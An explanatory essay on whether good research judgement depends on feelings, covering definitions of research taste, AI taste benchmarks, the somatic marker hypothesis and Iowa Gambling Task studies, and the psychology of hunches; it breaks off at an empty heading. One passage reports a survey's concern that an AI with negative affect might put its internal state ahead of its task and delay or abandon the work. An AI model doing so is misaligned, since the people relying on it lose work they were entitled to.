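# Does good research judgement depend on feelings such as conviction and hunches?

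## What are research judgement, hunches and conviction?

Research judgement is skill at deciding which questions to pursue, which experiments to run, which results to trust and when to stop. AI researchers mostly call it research taste, though some use that name only for the choice of problems or experiments. Researchers have to use it before they have the evidence. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a small language model suddenly learned to add long numbers halfway through its training. She could repeat the training with the data in a different order, compare the network's internal activity before and after the change, or delete parts of the network one by one to find which ones the skill depends on. Each experiment would take a week, and she has time for only one. She has found no reason in the papers she has read to prefer any of the three. Comparing the internal activity feels right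 to her, and the other two ideas bore her a little, so she makes the comparison.

Her feeling may sum up years of watching similar experiments succeed and fail. It may also be left over from last month, when she enjoyed using the same method on something else. Or perhaps she had already settled on the comparison for reasons she never noticed, and the feeling came afterwards and had no effect on her choice. Whether good research judgement depends on feelings is partly a question of which of these is typical. The question has also become practical, because AI companies are building automated researchers, systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. These systems may or may not need something that works like her feeling.

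### The four decisions

Choosing one of three experiments is a small part of research judgement. The researcher first had to decide whether the jump in arithmetic was worth a week's work. If the comparison shows a striking change in one layer of the network, she will have to judge whether the change is real or a result of how she measured it. If three more weeks produce only confusing results, she will have to decide whether to continue.

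*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says people still have an advantage over AI in three of these decisions: picking the problems that matter, knowing which results to believe, and recognising a dead end. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, defines research taste as the choice of experiment, made before anyone knows the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it to include the choice of problems and experiments and the interpretation of results, but they test only the experimental part. They fix the problem and measure how much computing a researcher needs to match an expert's score, so a researcher who needs half as much has twice the taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the term for judging and proposing ideas with potential for long-term scientific impact. A person or a system could do well on one of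 these measures and badly on another, so a headline about "taste" is hard to interpret without knowing which decision the test involved.

LessWrong's *Research Taste*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a common definition of taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Under this definition, good taste depends on intuition automatically. To leave the question open, research judgement can be defined by how good the decisions are, however a person or a machine reaches them.

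### Two ways to divide research taste

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (working out what neural networks compute internally), defines taste as whatever guides the open-ended decisions in a research project. He says it has two main sources. One is intuition, the quick, gut-level sense that a direction is promising or that an explanation is too simple. The other is a conceptual framework, meaning explicit knowledge of how the systems under study work, what earlier research found and which methods suit which questions. A researcher can use this framework to explain why an experiment ought to work, and to overrule a gut feeling that points elsewhere. Nanda also includes a grasp of what the field is trying to achieve and a degree of conviction.

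He thinks taste is mostly learned. He compares intuition to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with examples, which are scarce in research. He also describes what taste feels like, including excitement at unexpected structure in the data, boredom, and a flinch from messy results. A badly designed experiment gives him a shifting unease, and he can keep thinking of other explanations for whatever it might show. Because the unease and the alternative explanations occur together, his introspection doesn't establish which of them he relies on.

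Researchers also distinguish strategic taste, which is skill at choosing the problem, from tactical taste, which is skill at choosing the experiment and the other steps within a project. Dropping a line of analysis after an afternoon is a tactical decision, while abandoning the project is a strategic one. Nanda points out that people can learn tactical taste faster. An experiment may give a result in minutes or days, but a researcher can wait months or years to find out whether the problem was a good one. If intuition comes from feedback, tactical hunches should deserve more trust than strategic ones, at least when they come from people early in their careers.

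The distinction also matters for AI, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's essay argues that the large remaining gap is in choosing goals, since Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents' proposals with the research that human communities go on to publish, found that the proposals share much of a community's general direction but seldom match its concrete approaches, which suggests that the weakness is tactical. The two findings may be compatible, because knowing which directions are popular is easier than knowing which problems are important, and running an experiment that someone else has specified is easier than thinking of it.

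### Affect, hunches and conviction

Psychologists use "affect" as a general word for felt states that are pleasant or unpleasant and more or less intense. It covers fear and joy, moods that last all day, and the slight pull the researcher felt towards one experiment. Most of the decision research is about this slight pull, which *Affect Risk and Decision Making* calls a "faint whisper of emotion". Theorists of emotion disagree about a great deal, and some propose as many as 27 dimensions of emotional experience, but *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports that pleasantness and intensity are perhaps the two they agree on most.

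Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2012), in *The Affect Heuristic*, give the usual definition of affect as a quality of goodness or badness that a person experiences as a feeling state, "with or without consciousness". It is not obvious what an unconscious feeling would be. Other researchers separate emotion from feeling. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* explains that the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs uses "emotion" for a functional state of the organism and "feeling" for the conscious experience of that state. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* likewise treats conscious feeling as one of several components of an emotion. In fear, the others include a faster heart rate, attention that turns towards the threat and an urge to freeze or run. These components usually act together but can operate partly on their own, so the part of an emotion that steers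 a decision might, in principle, operate in a creature or machine that feels nothing. The neutral term "affect-like signal" covers any fast summary signal, felt or not, that marks an option as good or bad and pushes behaviour accordingly.

A hunch is a judgement that something is promising or wrong, made before the person can give reasons. *Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016) retells the standard example, the Getty kouros, a statue that a seller offered to the J. Paul Getty Museum as ancient Greek. Experts declared it authentic after a year of technical tests. A former curator of the Metropolitan Museum of Art then doubted it at first glance, and other specialists also felt that something was wrong but could not say what. The paper lists four features of such intuitions from the literature: the person is barely aware of the process behind them, cannot summon or suppress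 them at will, forms them from experience, and feels moved to act on them. The story shows what a hunch is, but it is poor evidence that hunches are right, because scholars have never fully settled whether the statue is ancient or a forgery.

Hunches do not seem to require feeling. A chess player can see that a move is bad without being able to say why, and without feeling much about it. A much-cited definition by the management scholars Erik Dane and Michael Pratt does include feeling, describing intuitions as "affectively charged judgments". But Adinolfi and Loia (2022), in *Intuition as Emergence*, found that the studies behind that definition reported only that affect often is, can be or may be an input to intuition, not that it is a necessary one. They also note that work on expert intuition does not treat affect as a defining feature, and that philosophers from Aristotle onwards treated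 intuition as the means of grasping first principles, without suggesting that emotion was involved. Experiments are needed to show whether hunches normally involve affect.

Older writing uses "hunch" differently. Emotional Competency, a website about emotions, quotes Platt and Baker's 1931 definition of a scientific hunch as a clarifying idea that "springs into consciousness suddenly as a solution to a problem". Psychologists now call that insight. Unlike someone who has had an insight, a person with a hunch doesn't yet have the answer, only a leaning in some direction, and still has to do the experiment.

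Conviction is a strong, lasting sense that a line of work is right, which keeps a person at it through setbacks. A hunch can be brief, whereas conviction lasts and can rest on reasons that the person can state in full. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, studied conviction in finance, where investors must act although nobody can calculate the odds. One fund manager they discuss bought shares in a construction company worth about two billion euros after an accounting problem had cost it some 60 million. Six months later the company revealed another problem of about the same size. By the manager's own calculation nothing important had changed, but he lost his conviction when he saw people he knew selling and the price down by about 14%. He "just couldn't hang on anymore". The shares later recovered all they had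 lost.

Conviction looks better in that story because we know how it ended. If a third and larger hole had appeared in the accounts, selling would have looked like good judgement, and Tuckett and Nikolic say that there was no right answer at any stage without knowing the outcome. Researchers know the failure of holding on too long just as well as that of giving up too soon. The first failure listed in *Research Taste Exercises*, by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, is becoming too attached to one direction and falling for sunk costs. Nanda similarly complains that people generally acquire conviction long before their intuitions are any good.

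Stated confidence is the probability a person gives when asked how likely a judgement is to be correct. It is the easiest of these things to check. If a researcher gives 70% to a hundred predictions and about seventy come true, she is well calibrated. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* describes the standard approach, in which psychologists ask for a confidence report after each decision and see how closely the reports track the chance of being correct. They have done this almost entirely with questions that have a right answer, such as those in trivia and memory tests, whereas "which problem should I work on?" doesn't clearly have one.

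Feeling confident and stating confidence have different origins. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, distinguish metacognitive judgements, which people reach by deliberate inference about their own thinking, from metacognitive feelings, which come from an automatic evaluation of it. A contestant on the quiz show *University Challenge* who presses the buzzer before the answer has come to mind is acting on a feeling of knowing. Fernández Velasco and Loev regard such feelings as a kind of affect because they are pleasant or unpleasant. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic Feelings*, hold that confidence, doubt and curiosity are distinct from the standard emotions but seem to play similar roles in motivating and regulating thought. On either view, the feelings relevant to research include quiet ones such as doubt, which even a scientist who never gets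 excited may rely on.

Confidence that an experiment will succeed is also different from thinking it worth running. In Kanke's study, each AI agent proposed five small experiments, gave the probability that each would pass a threshold fixed in advance, and separately ranked the five by how much they deserved pursuit. Reviewers judged that some of the experiments went beyond the starting paper in a way that was not obvious. These bolder experiments passed their thresholds less often than the rest, but they were sound, valuable and new at least as often. A researcher can sensibly rank an experiment first while giving it a one-in-ten chance of success. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it. A researcher who feels that an experiment is "right" may not know whether she expects it to succeed or only expects to learn from it.

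### Four meanings of "depends on"

The claim that good research judgement depends on feelings can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

On the causal reading, feelings cause researchers' choices, so a researcher with the same information but different feelings would have run a different experiment. Scientists' testimony is relevant evidence but cannot settle the question alone, because people tend to invent explanations of their own thinking. A better test is to change the feeling while keeping the information the same. Psychologists have done this with simpler judgements. In one experiment that Fernández Velasco and Loev describe, people took a recognition test while a vibration under the seat, too weak to notice, sometimes coincided with the item on the screen. The vibration made them more likely to say they had seen the item before, whether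 or not they had, so it changed their answers without making them more accurate.

On the information reading, feelings predict what will work. This is independent of the causal reading, because a feeling can sway a choice without predicting anything, as the vibration did, and an accurate feeling can be ignored. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* argues that people use their feelings as information, but people could do this even if their feelings were inaccurate. Testing the information reading would require recording the feeling before the experiment, comparing it with the result, and checking whether it predicted anything that the researcher's explicit reasons did not. This is difficult in ordinary research. Scientists rarely run the experiments they feel bad about, so nobody learns how those would have gone. They also work harder on the ones they love, which can make a hunch come true. Kanke's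 design avoids both problems, for AI agents at least, by having a separate system carry out every proposal, including the ones the agent ranked last.

The necessity reading is the much stronger claim that nobody can choose well without felt or bodily emotion. Its best-known support comes from patients who made poor decisions after brain injuries that left their intelligence largely intact. These cases led the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio to propose that bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, guide choice. Because the claim is universal, a single clear counterexample would refute it. An AI system with no body that chose research as well as good scientists do would refute the bodily version. It would refute the version about feeling only if we could also show that the system felt nothing, and there is no accepted test for that.

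On the functional reading, good choice requires something that does the job feelings do in people, whether or not it is felt. That job is to compress a lot of experience into a quick judgement of good or bad, early enough to guide the next step. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) takes this view of machines. It treats emotion-like control as a family of rules of thumb for choosing actions with limited resources, and argues that an agent can use them without ascribing any feelings to itself. The value functions of reinforcement learning, which estimate how much future reward to expect from the present situation, are an obvious candidate for this job.

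Much of the dispute over whether AI needs emotion mixes the last two readings with a third subject, the display of emotion to users. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of that dispute, reports critics who say that emotion is irrelevant to the core task of many AI systems, and others who warn that emotional robots offer an illusion of friendship. Neither objection applies to the functional reading, which is about how a system chooses. A more relevant concern in the survey is that a system with negative affect might prioritise regulating its own internal state over its task, and so delay or abandon the work, much as a person might drop a sound project because it has become unpleasant.

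The functional reading is the easiest of the four to accidentally make true by definition. If "something that does the same job" covers any process that ends in a good choice, then every good researcher has it and the claim is empty. The phrase must refer to a signal that is distinguishable from step-by-step reasoning and could be weakened or removed while the reasoning stayed intact. We could then test the claim by removing the signal and seeing whether the choices get worse.

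## Does losing emotional signals damage decision-making?

Damasio first proposed somatic markers to explain one patient's troubles. The patient was known first as EVR and later as Elliot. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, describe him as a successful accountant with a family and a normal social life. When he was 35, surgeons operated on a brain tumour and removed his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Afterwards he was so often late and so disorganised at work that he lost his job, and he lost his savings in an ill-judged business partnership. His marriage soon ended. He found several more jobs but could not keep any of them.

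None of this showed in Elliot's test results. He scored normally or better on tests of intelligence, memory and social understanding, and he could talk about business and the economy with above-average knowledge. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis* that his attention, working memory and mental flexibility were also intact. Damasio was struck by how little Elliot seemed to feel. Tests then found that Elliot and other patients with similar damage had abnormal bodily reactions and reports of feeling, but only when the material was emotional. Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion was causing the bad decisions.

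Damasio may have been right, but Elliot's case can't prove it. The brain tissue Elliot lost could have supported both emotion and a separate ability to plan or change course that the tests missed. The same caution applies when others cite such patients, as the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has done in discussing what AI systems lack. To make a stronger case, Damasio needed a more specific theory and a laboratory task that patients like Elliot would fail.

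### The somatic marker hypothesis

According to the theory, people learn emotional signals from good and bad outcomes. Suppose a researcher spends a month on a dataset with unreliable labels, the project collapses, and her stomach sinks. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that kind of project to that bodily state. When she next considers a similar project, the link brings back the state, now called a somatic marker, before she has weighed the pros and cons. Damasio compares a negative marker to an "alarm bell" and a positive one to a "beacon of incentive". The researcher discards options with negative markers early and saves her slow, explicit reasoning for the few that remain. Markers also help keep an option in attention and working memory, and they can have all these effects without her noticing them.

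The state can return by two routes. In the "body loop", her stomach actually tightens and her brain senses the change. In the "as-if loop", her brain bypasses the body and represents the change it would expect, which is quicker. A person who has lost both routes has only explicit reasoning left. In an open-ended situation that reasoning could go on indefinitely, so the theory predicts that the person will either fail to decide or make choices that other people would reject at once.

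Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis in the work of Damasio and his colleagues. Damasio sometimes writes that markers are necessary for decisions and sometimes only that they help, and he varies on whether they make decisions faster, more accurate or both. The versions also differ on when markers act. Markers might alert a person to the need for a decision, help her think of options or weigh them, or move her to act on her choice. This last difference is important for research judgement, because someone who never notices that her project needs rethinking has a different problem from someone who cannot tell which of two experiments is better.

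### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce Elliot's difficulties. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. She is told that some decks are worse than others, but not how many cards she will draw. Every card pays a fixed amount, and some cards also carry a loss. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the first ten cards of each deck.

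| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | 1,000 − 1,250 = −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | $1,250, on card 9 | 1,000 − 1,250 = −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | $50 each on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | 500 − 250 = +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | $250, on card 10 | 500 − 250 = +$250 |

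On average, a card from a bad deck costs the player $25 and a card from a good deck earns her $25. But a bad deck can look better at first. After eight cards from each, deck B, a bad deck, has paid $800, while deck D, a good one, has paid only $400. The ninth card of deck B then carries a $1,250 penalty.

In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad ones. Elliot played several times and never improved. The Iowa group then measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Patients and healthy players both reacted after wins and losses. With experience, the healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they drew a card, and more strongly before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not develop this anticipatory response, which the group treated as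 a sign of the somatic marker.

Their most famous experiment, published in 1997, also tracked what the players knew. The researchers stopped ten healthy people and six patients about every ten cards to ask what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues describe four stages in the healthy players' progress. In the "pre-punishment" stage, players had not yet lost any money. In the "pre-hunch" stage, from about card 10, they had lost money but had no idea which decks were better. At about card 50 they reached the "hunch" stage and could say that some decks seemed riskier, though not why. Most reached the "conceptual" stage at about card 80 and could explain the difference.

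During the pre-hunch stage, the healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the bad decks and began to favour the good ones. About 30% of them never reached the conceptual stage but still played normally. Half of the patients reached that stage and understood the decks, but they kept choosing badly.

The group concluded from these results that a bodily signal can steer people before they know what they are doing, and that knowledge is not enough without the signal. The second conclusion is closer to Elliot's troubles and has held up better, although it rests on only three patients in this experiment.

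### Did the players already know?

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than the Iowa group's open-ended questions revealed. They asked 20 people to play the game, rate each deck and estimate how much it would win or lose them. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain their choices, and they identified the better decks more reliably than they chose them. Another 20 people answered only the original, vaguer questions and played just as well, so the detailed questions had probably not taught players which decks were better. Maia and McClelland concluded that the results could be explained without unconscious markers.

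The Iowa group replied in 2005 that the hypothesis was about emotion and did not depend on players being unaware of the odds. An emotional signal could still help someone choose the better deck when they already knew which it was. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat, because the group had earlier presented the sweating as evidence of an unconscious process. Bechara and colleagues made a stronger reply when they asked why the patients who understood the decks did not sweat, if knowledge of the decks causes the sweating. A critic can answer that the brain damage separately broke the link between knowing and sweating, but the experiment does not show that either.

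Maia and McClelland had not measured skin conductance, so the bodily signal might still have come before the knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both skin conductance and knowledge in 32 people. Most had useful knowledge by about card 40, and before they had it, their anticipatory responses did not differ between the good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the 1997 experiment never found a statistically significant difference in anticipatory sweating between decks. In a result more favourable to Damasio, players who later showed knowledge had reacted more strongly to losses on the bad decks than to losses on the good decks, even before that knowledge appeared. Emotional reactions to losses may therefore help people learn, but the bad decks also carry bigger losses, so stronger reactions to them would be expected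 anyway.

*Emotion-based learning*, a review that defends the emotional account, objects that Maia and McClelland's questions measured what players knew about the decks but not what they felt about them. Dunn and colleagues similarly allow that a player who calls a deck "bad" may be putting a feeling into words. If so, some of the early "knowledge" is a conscious hunch. That would be consistent with feelings guiding choice, but it would not support the claim that they do so before the player is aware of anything.

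Both sides had also assumed that healthy players learn to choose for the long run. When Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data, they found that players mostly followed how often a deck won, which drew them to deck B. Dunn and colleagues report that about a fifth of healthy adults choose mostly from the bad decks. These findings are a problem for a theory in which healthy emotion produces foresight. After eight wins and one large loss, a person might still feel rather positive about deck B.

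### Were the patients only slow to change course?

The bad decks look better at the start of the game, so players come to prefer them and must then give them up to do well. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and some patients with ventromedial damage are poor at it. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes how Fellows and Farah tested whether this explains the patients' poor play. They reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start, and the patients then played about as well as healthy people. If these patients still lacked somatic markers, they evidently did not need them to learn which decks lost money.

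Bechara and colleagues answered that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon a deck, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that their patients did leave a bad deck after a loss, but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players. One analysis found that the patients' choices depended mainly on the latest outcome and little on earlier ones. Many patients with this damage also do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires people to drop one sorting rule and adopt another.

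Other evidence suggests that reversal learning is not the whole explanation. Wright and Rakow report an experiment by Turnbull and colleagues in which people with schizophrenia played the original game as well as healthy people did. When the experimenters then changed which decks were good, the patients with the most severe negative symptoms performed near chance. So a person can learn the original game despite being poor at reversals.

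The reshuffling experiment is still the more direct test, because it used patients with the relevant brain damage. The Iowa group's reply to it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If anything that makes a person give up a losing option counts as a somatic marker, the claim that people need markers to give up losing options is true by definition.

### Does the signal have to come from the body?

Studies of people who get little feedback from their bodies test the body loop more directly. Dunn and colleagues describe a study by Heims and colleagues of six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that abolishes automatic bodily responses such as sweating. The hypothesis predicts that they would play badly, but they chose the good decks more often than healthy people did. North and O'Carroll tested people with spinal cord injuries at the neck, which block much of the feedback from the body,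 and found no deficit. The main contrary result came from 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a nerve disorder that reduces signals from the body to the brain. They played slightly worse than healthy people, but when Dunn and colleagues wrote, the Iowa group had published that study only as conference abstracts.

Defenders can say that the patients still had other sources of feedback, such as hormones and facial muscles, or that they had come to rely on the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues doubt that the as-if loop could have compensated in patients with autonomic failure. People who have had the disease for a long time have less grey matter in two brain regions that belong to the loop, so they should have shown at least some impairment. Nobody can block every signal from the body and the as-if loop at the same time, which makes the full hypothesis almost impossible to refute.

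*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, entirely rejects the idea that emotions guide decisions through signals from the body. It treats Damasio's proposal as a weakened version of the James–Lange theory, the nineteenth-century idea that emotional feelings arise from changes in the body.

### Does the sweating predict good choices?

Even in healthy people, it is unclear what the anticipatory response measures. In the original game, the bad decks have both the worst long-run value and the largest wins and losses. Tomb and colleagues separated the two by giving the larger wins and losses to the good decks. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but now they sweated more before drawing from them. The response may therefore track how much money is at stake. Damasio and his colleagues replied that markers can be positive as well as negative.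 This is consistent with the theory, but it means an observer can no longer predict from heavier sweating whether a player will choose a deck or avoid it.

Players also differ a great deal. Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a version of the game and divided them into good, moderate and poor performers. Only the good performers sweated more before choosing from the bad decks, though the moderate group also learned the game.

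Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined the studies of healthy people. Across 15 of them, the correlation between anticipatory skin conductance and good play was 0.22, or about 5% of the variation. In the eight studies that compared responses before good and bad decks, as the theory requires, the correlation was only 0.10, or about 1% of the variation. Even that is probably an overestimate, because null results tend to go unpublished.

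In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) argue that most researchers in this area have asked the wrong question. Researchers usually average each player's responses over all 100 draws and then compare players. This shows whether people who sweat more play better, which might only be because they are paying more attention. But the hypothesis is about what happens within one person from one draw to the next. In a reanalysis of data from 49 people, they found that when a player's sweat response was one standard deviation above her own average, the odds that she would draw from a risky deck were 14% higher. The effect appeared mainly in the first 30 draws.

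The player draws from the risky deck after the response, which seems backwards if the response is a warning. A defender could say that thinking about the risky deck triggers the warning, and that when she heeds it she takes a good card, so the researchers record the response under "good deck". But ordinary nervousness before a gamble would produce the same pattern. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues also note that the theory's proponents regard the evidence for the body loop as its weakest point.

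Tests with other games have given the theory even less support. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) reports three studies by Wright and Rakow in which people pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points, which players lost if the balloon burst before they banked them. Players sweated more after a burst, as the theory predicts, but their sweating did not predict whether they would pump again or stop.

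In their 2023 paper, Wright and Rakow had people choose between two money machines. One paid out half the time. The other paid out 70% of the time for 40 turns and then, without warning, only 30%. Players learned which machine was better and partly adjusted after the change. Anticipatory skin conductance did not reliably predict good choices in this study or in a longer version with a second change. But each study had only 36 participants, so a small effect remains possible, and Wright and Rakow call for much larger samples.

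All of these studies measure a bodily response and look for a correlation. Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues changed the feeling instead in *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*. They had 134 people play the card game and showed some of them a disgusting image whenever they chose from a good deck. These players made worse choices in the first 20 draws. Other players saw the image whenever they chose from a bad deck, and it did not help them. Anticipatory skin conductance and heart rate showed no effect in any group. In an earlier study by Pittig and colleagues, people with a phobia of spiders avoided any deck that came with spider pictures. This made their play safer when the pictures came with the bad decks and riskier when they came with the good ones.

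These experiments are better evidence that feelings affect choices than the sweating is. But the experimenters decided which deck would feel unpleasant, so the results aren't evidence that feelings are generally informative. The feeling improved choices only when the unpleasant deck was also a bad one.

### What is left of the hypothesis?

The clinical observation still holds. Some people with ventromedial damage make disastrous decisions despite scoring well on intelligence tests, and some can tell which option is better but don't choose it. Dunn and colleagues also find reasonable support for the brain regions that Damasio proposed. It is less certain that these decisions result from a lack of emotion. The same paper describes a patient, RMB, whose brain damage included part of the ventromedial region and who failed the card game despite reacting normally to emotional pictures. Bechara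 and colleagues themselves acknowledge that in certain tasks patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people do.

The evidence weighs against the claim that unconscious bodily signals guide players before they know anything. It also weighs against the claim that good choices require feedback from the body, since people with autonomic failure played the game well. The as-if version hasn't been ruled out, largely because it is so hard to test. It makes the much more modest claim that the brain needs a quick way to represent how good or bad an option is, which is close to the functional reading.

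Linquist and Bartol interpret Elliot's case differently. In the laboratory, he could reason well about hypothetical problems much like those he mishandled in life. An early paper by Eslinger and Damasio suggested that this was because an experimenter states a problem in words and all at once, whereas in life the relevant facts arrive at different times and nobody announces that a decision is due. Linquist and Bartol argue that markers, if they matter at all, probably help people notice that they have a decision to make, or act once they have made it, but see little sign that markers help with thinking up options or weighing them.

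On this view, a researcher without emotional signals might still compare three experiments well. She would have more trouble noticing that her project had stalled, or making herself abandon it after deciding that she should. This is a conjecture based on a small number of patients, but it fits the patients who worked out which decks were bad and still kept drawing from them.

### How much is a card game like a research project?

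As in research, early results in the card game can make the worse option look better. In most other respects, the game is much easier. The player makes 100 choices in at most about an hour, sees each result in dollars within seconds, and can return to the same deck as often as she likes. A researcher chooses relatively few projects in a career, gets slow feedback on them, and gets none on the projects she rejected. Intuition seems to need quick, clear and repeated feedback to become reliable, so the game should be a favourable setting for learned hunches.

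If bodily signals add so little in the game, they may add even less to the choice of a project. But the game also favours explicit reasoning. Maia and McClelland pointed out that players have time to deliberate and see their results as numbers, so they can work out the answer without help from emotion. A researcher choosing a problem has no such numbers and may have to rely more on feeling. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters more.

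The payoffs also differ. Deck B wins nearly every time and occasionally loses a great deal, whereas ambitious research mostly fails and occasionally succeeds by enough to outweigh the failures. The Iowa group also tested a version of the game closer to this, in which the good decks brought larger immediate losses but even larger gains later. Patients with ventromedial damage did badly at that version too. The group did not report anticipatory skin conductance for it, so the study cannot show whether a bodily signal helped healthy players tolerate the losses.

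The game is probably a fair model of small tactical choices, such as which of several quick analyses to run next. For choices on the scale of a research project, Elliot's life is a better comparison. He had to choose business partners and jobs with slow and ambiguous feedback, and he did this much worse after his operation. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because the operation may have taken away more than his emotions.

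## What produces a hunch, and when is it right?

Psychologists have two main explanations for how hunches form, and neither requires a signal from the body. According to the recognition account, the situation resembles ones the person has met before, and memory supplies the answer. According to the fluency account, people process coherent material more easily, the ease feels slightly good, and they take that feeling as a sign that the material is coherent. Only the fluency account requires a feeling, so evidence for it is evidence that at least some hunches depend on feelings.

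### Recognition

The recognition account grew out of research on chess. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe Adriaan de Groot's finding that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces and needs about a decade of serious play to learn them. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation brings up stored information that contains the answer.

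Gary Klein found something similar among commanders of fire crews. They usually considered only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire and had a hunch about what to do. He then tested this first plan deliberately by imagining carrying it out, and changed or replaced it if he foresaw a problem. A researcher who glances at a failed training run and suspects the learning rate can likewise test her hunch by asking whether a bad learning rate would explain everything else she sees.

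People can recognise cues that their field has not yet written down. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and identified the cues, including some that nobody had yet published. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. On Simon's account, a nurse recognised the illness much as she would notice that a friend looks tired. She may well have felt alarm as she looked at the baby, but on this account the alarm was not how she detected the illness.

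Recognising patterns from memory works best in familiar situations, but researchers often want hunches about new ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that creative intuitions also come from patterns in memory, but ones that few people can find. Their example is a puzzle that asks for a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people quickly find *sky*, but everyone accepts it when they hear it.

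### Sensing an answer before finding it

In 1990, Kenneth Bowers and colleagues used puzzles of this kind to study hunches. They mixed solvable word triads with triads that had no common associate. Macmillan's *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, a textbook illustration of the experiment, reports that people who could not find the common associate could still reliably choose which triads had one.

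The ability is real but modest. In a later brain-imaging study, *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, people called 75% of the solvable triads coherent. They said they already knew the answer for 31%, and they called another 43% coherent without knowing why. So when they did not know the answer to a solvable triad, they called it coherent about 63% of the time, compared with 49% for unsolvable triads. Their hunches were better than a coin toss, but a person who trusted every one would have wasted a lot of time on triads with no answer.

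*A fluency-affect intuition model* (Topolinski, 2009) breaks this kind of hunch into steps. Someone reads *milk*, *cloud* and *rabbit*. Each word slightly activates *white* in her memory, but not enough for her to notice. When she reaches *rabbit*, the partly active *white* makes it easier to read. The unexpected ease brings a brief, faint pleasure, and if asked whether the three words belong together, she uses that pleasure to answer yes.

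Topolinski and Fritz Strack tested the steps separately. In one experiment, people who did not know that any of the triads had solutions read a triad and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. They recognised *white* faster after its own triad than after an unsolvable one, and more slowly after a triad that pointed to another word. In another, people confirmed that all three words of a triad were real 57 milliseconds faster if the triad was solvable. In other tests, people liked the solvable triads more.

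In the most important test of the role of feeling, Topolinski and Strack gave people another explanation for the faint pleasure. People who could attribute the feeling to something irrelevant could no longer tell solvable triads from unsolvable ones, even though the words and whatever they had activated in memory were the same. This is good evidence for the causal reading of "depends on", because people judged differently once they stopped trusting the feeling. It also supports the information reading, since the feeling had been helping them.

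But the feeling depends on how easily we process an idea, and a research idea can be easy to process for reasons unrelated to its merit. The researcher may have heard it at three conferences, or a colleague may have explained it well. Nobody controls for such influences in research proposals. Word triads are a more favourable case because the experimenters used equally common words of similar length in both solvable and unsolvable triads, which left coherence as the main source of ease.

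Deliberate effort also seems to interfere with hunches. When Topolinski and Strack told people about the common associates and asked them to search for one, reading a triad no longer made its solution easier to recognise. Topolinski suggests that trying out candidates one after another disturbs the balanced activation produced by simply reading the words. If so, a researcher might benefit from noting her first impression of a proposal before analysing it.

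### Does the feeling grow as the answer gets closer?

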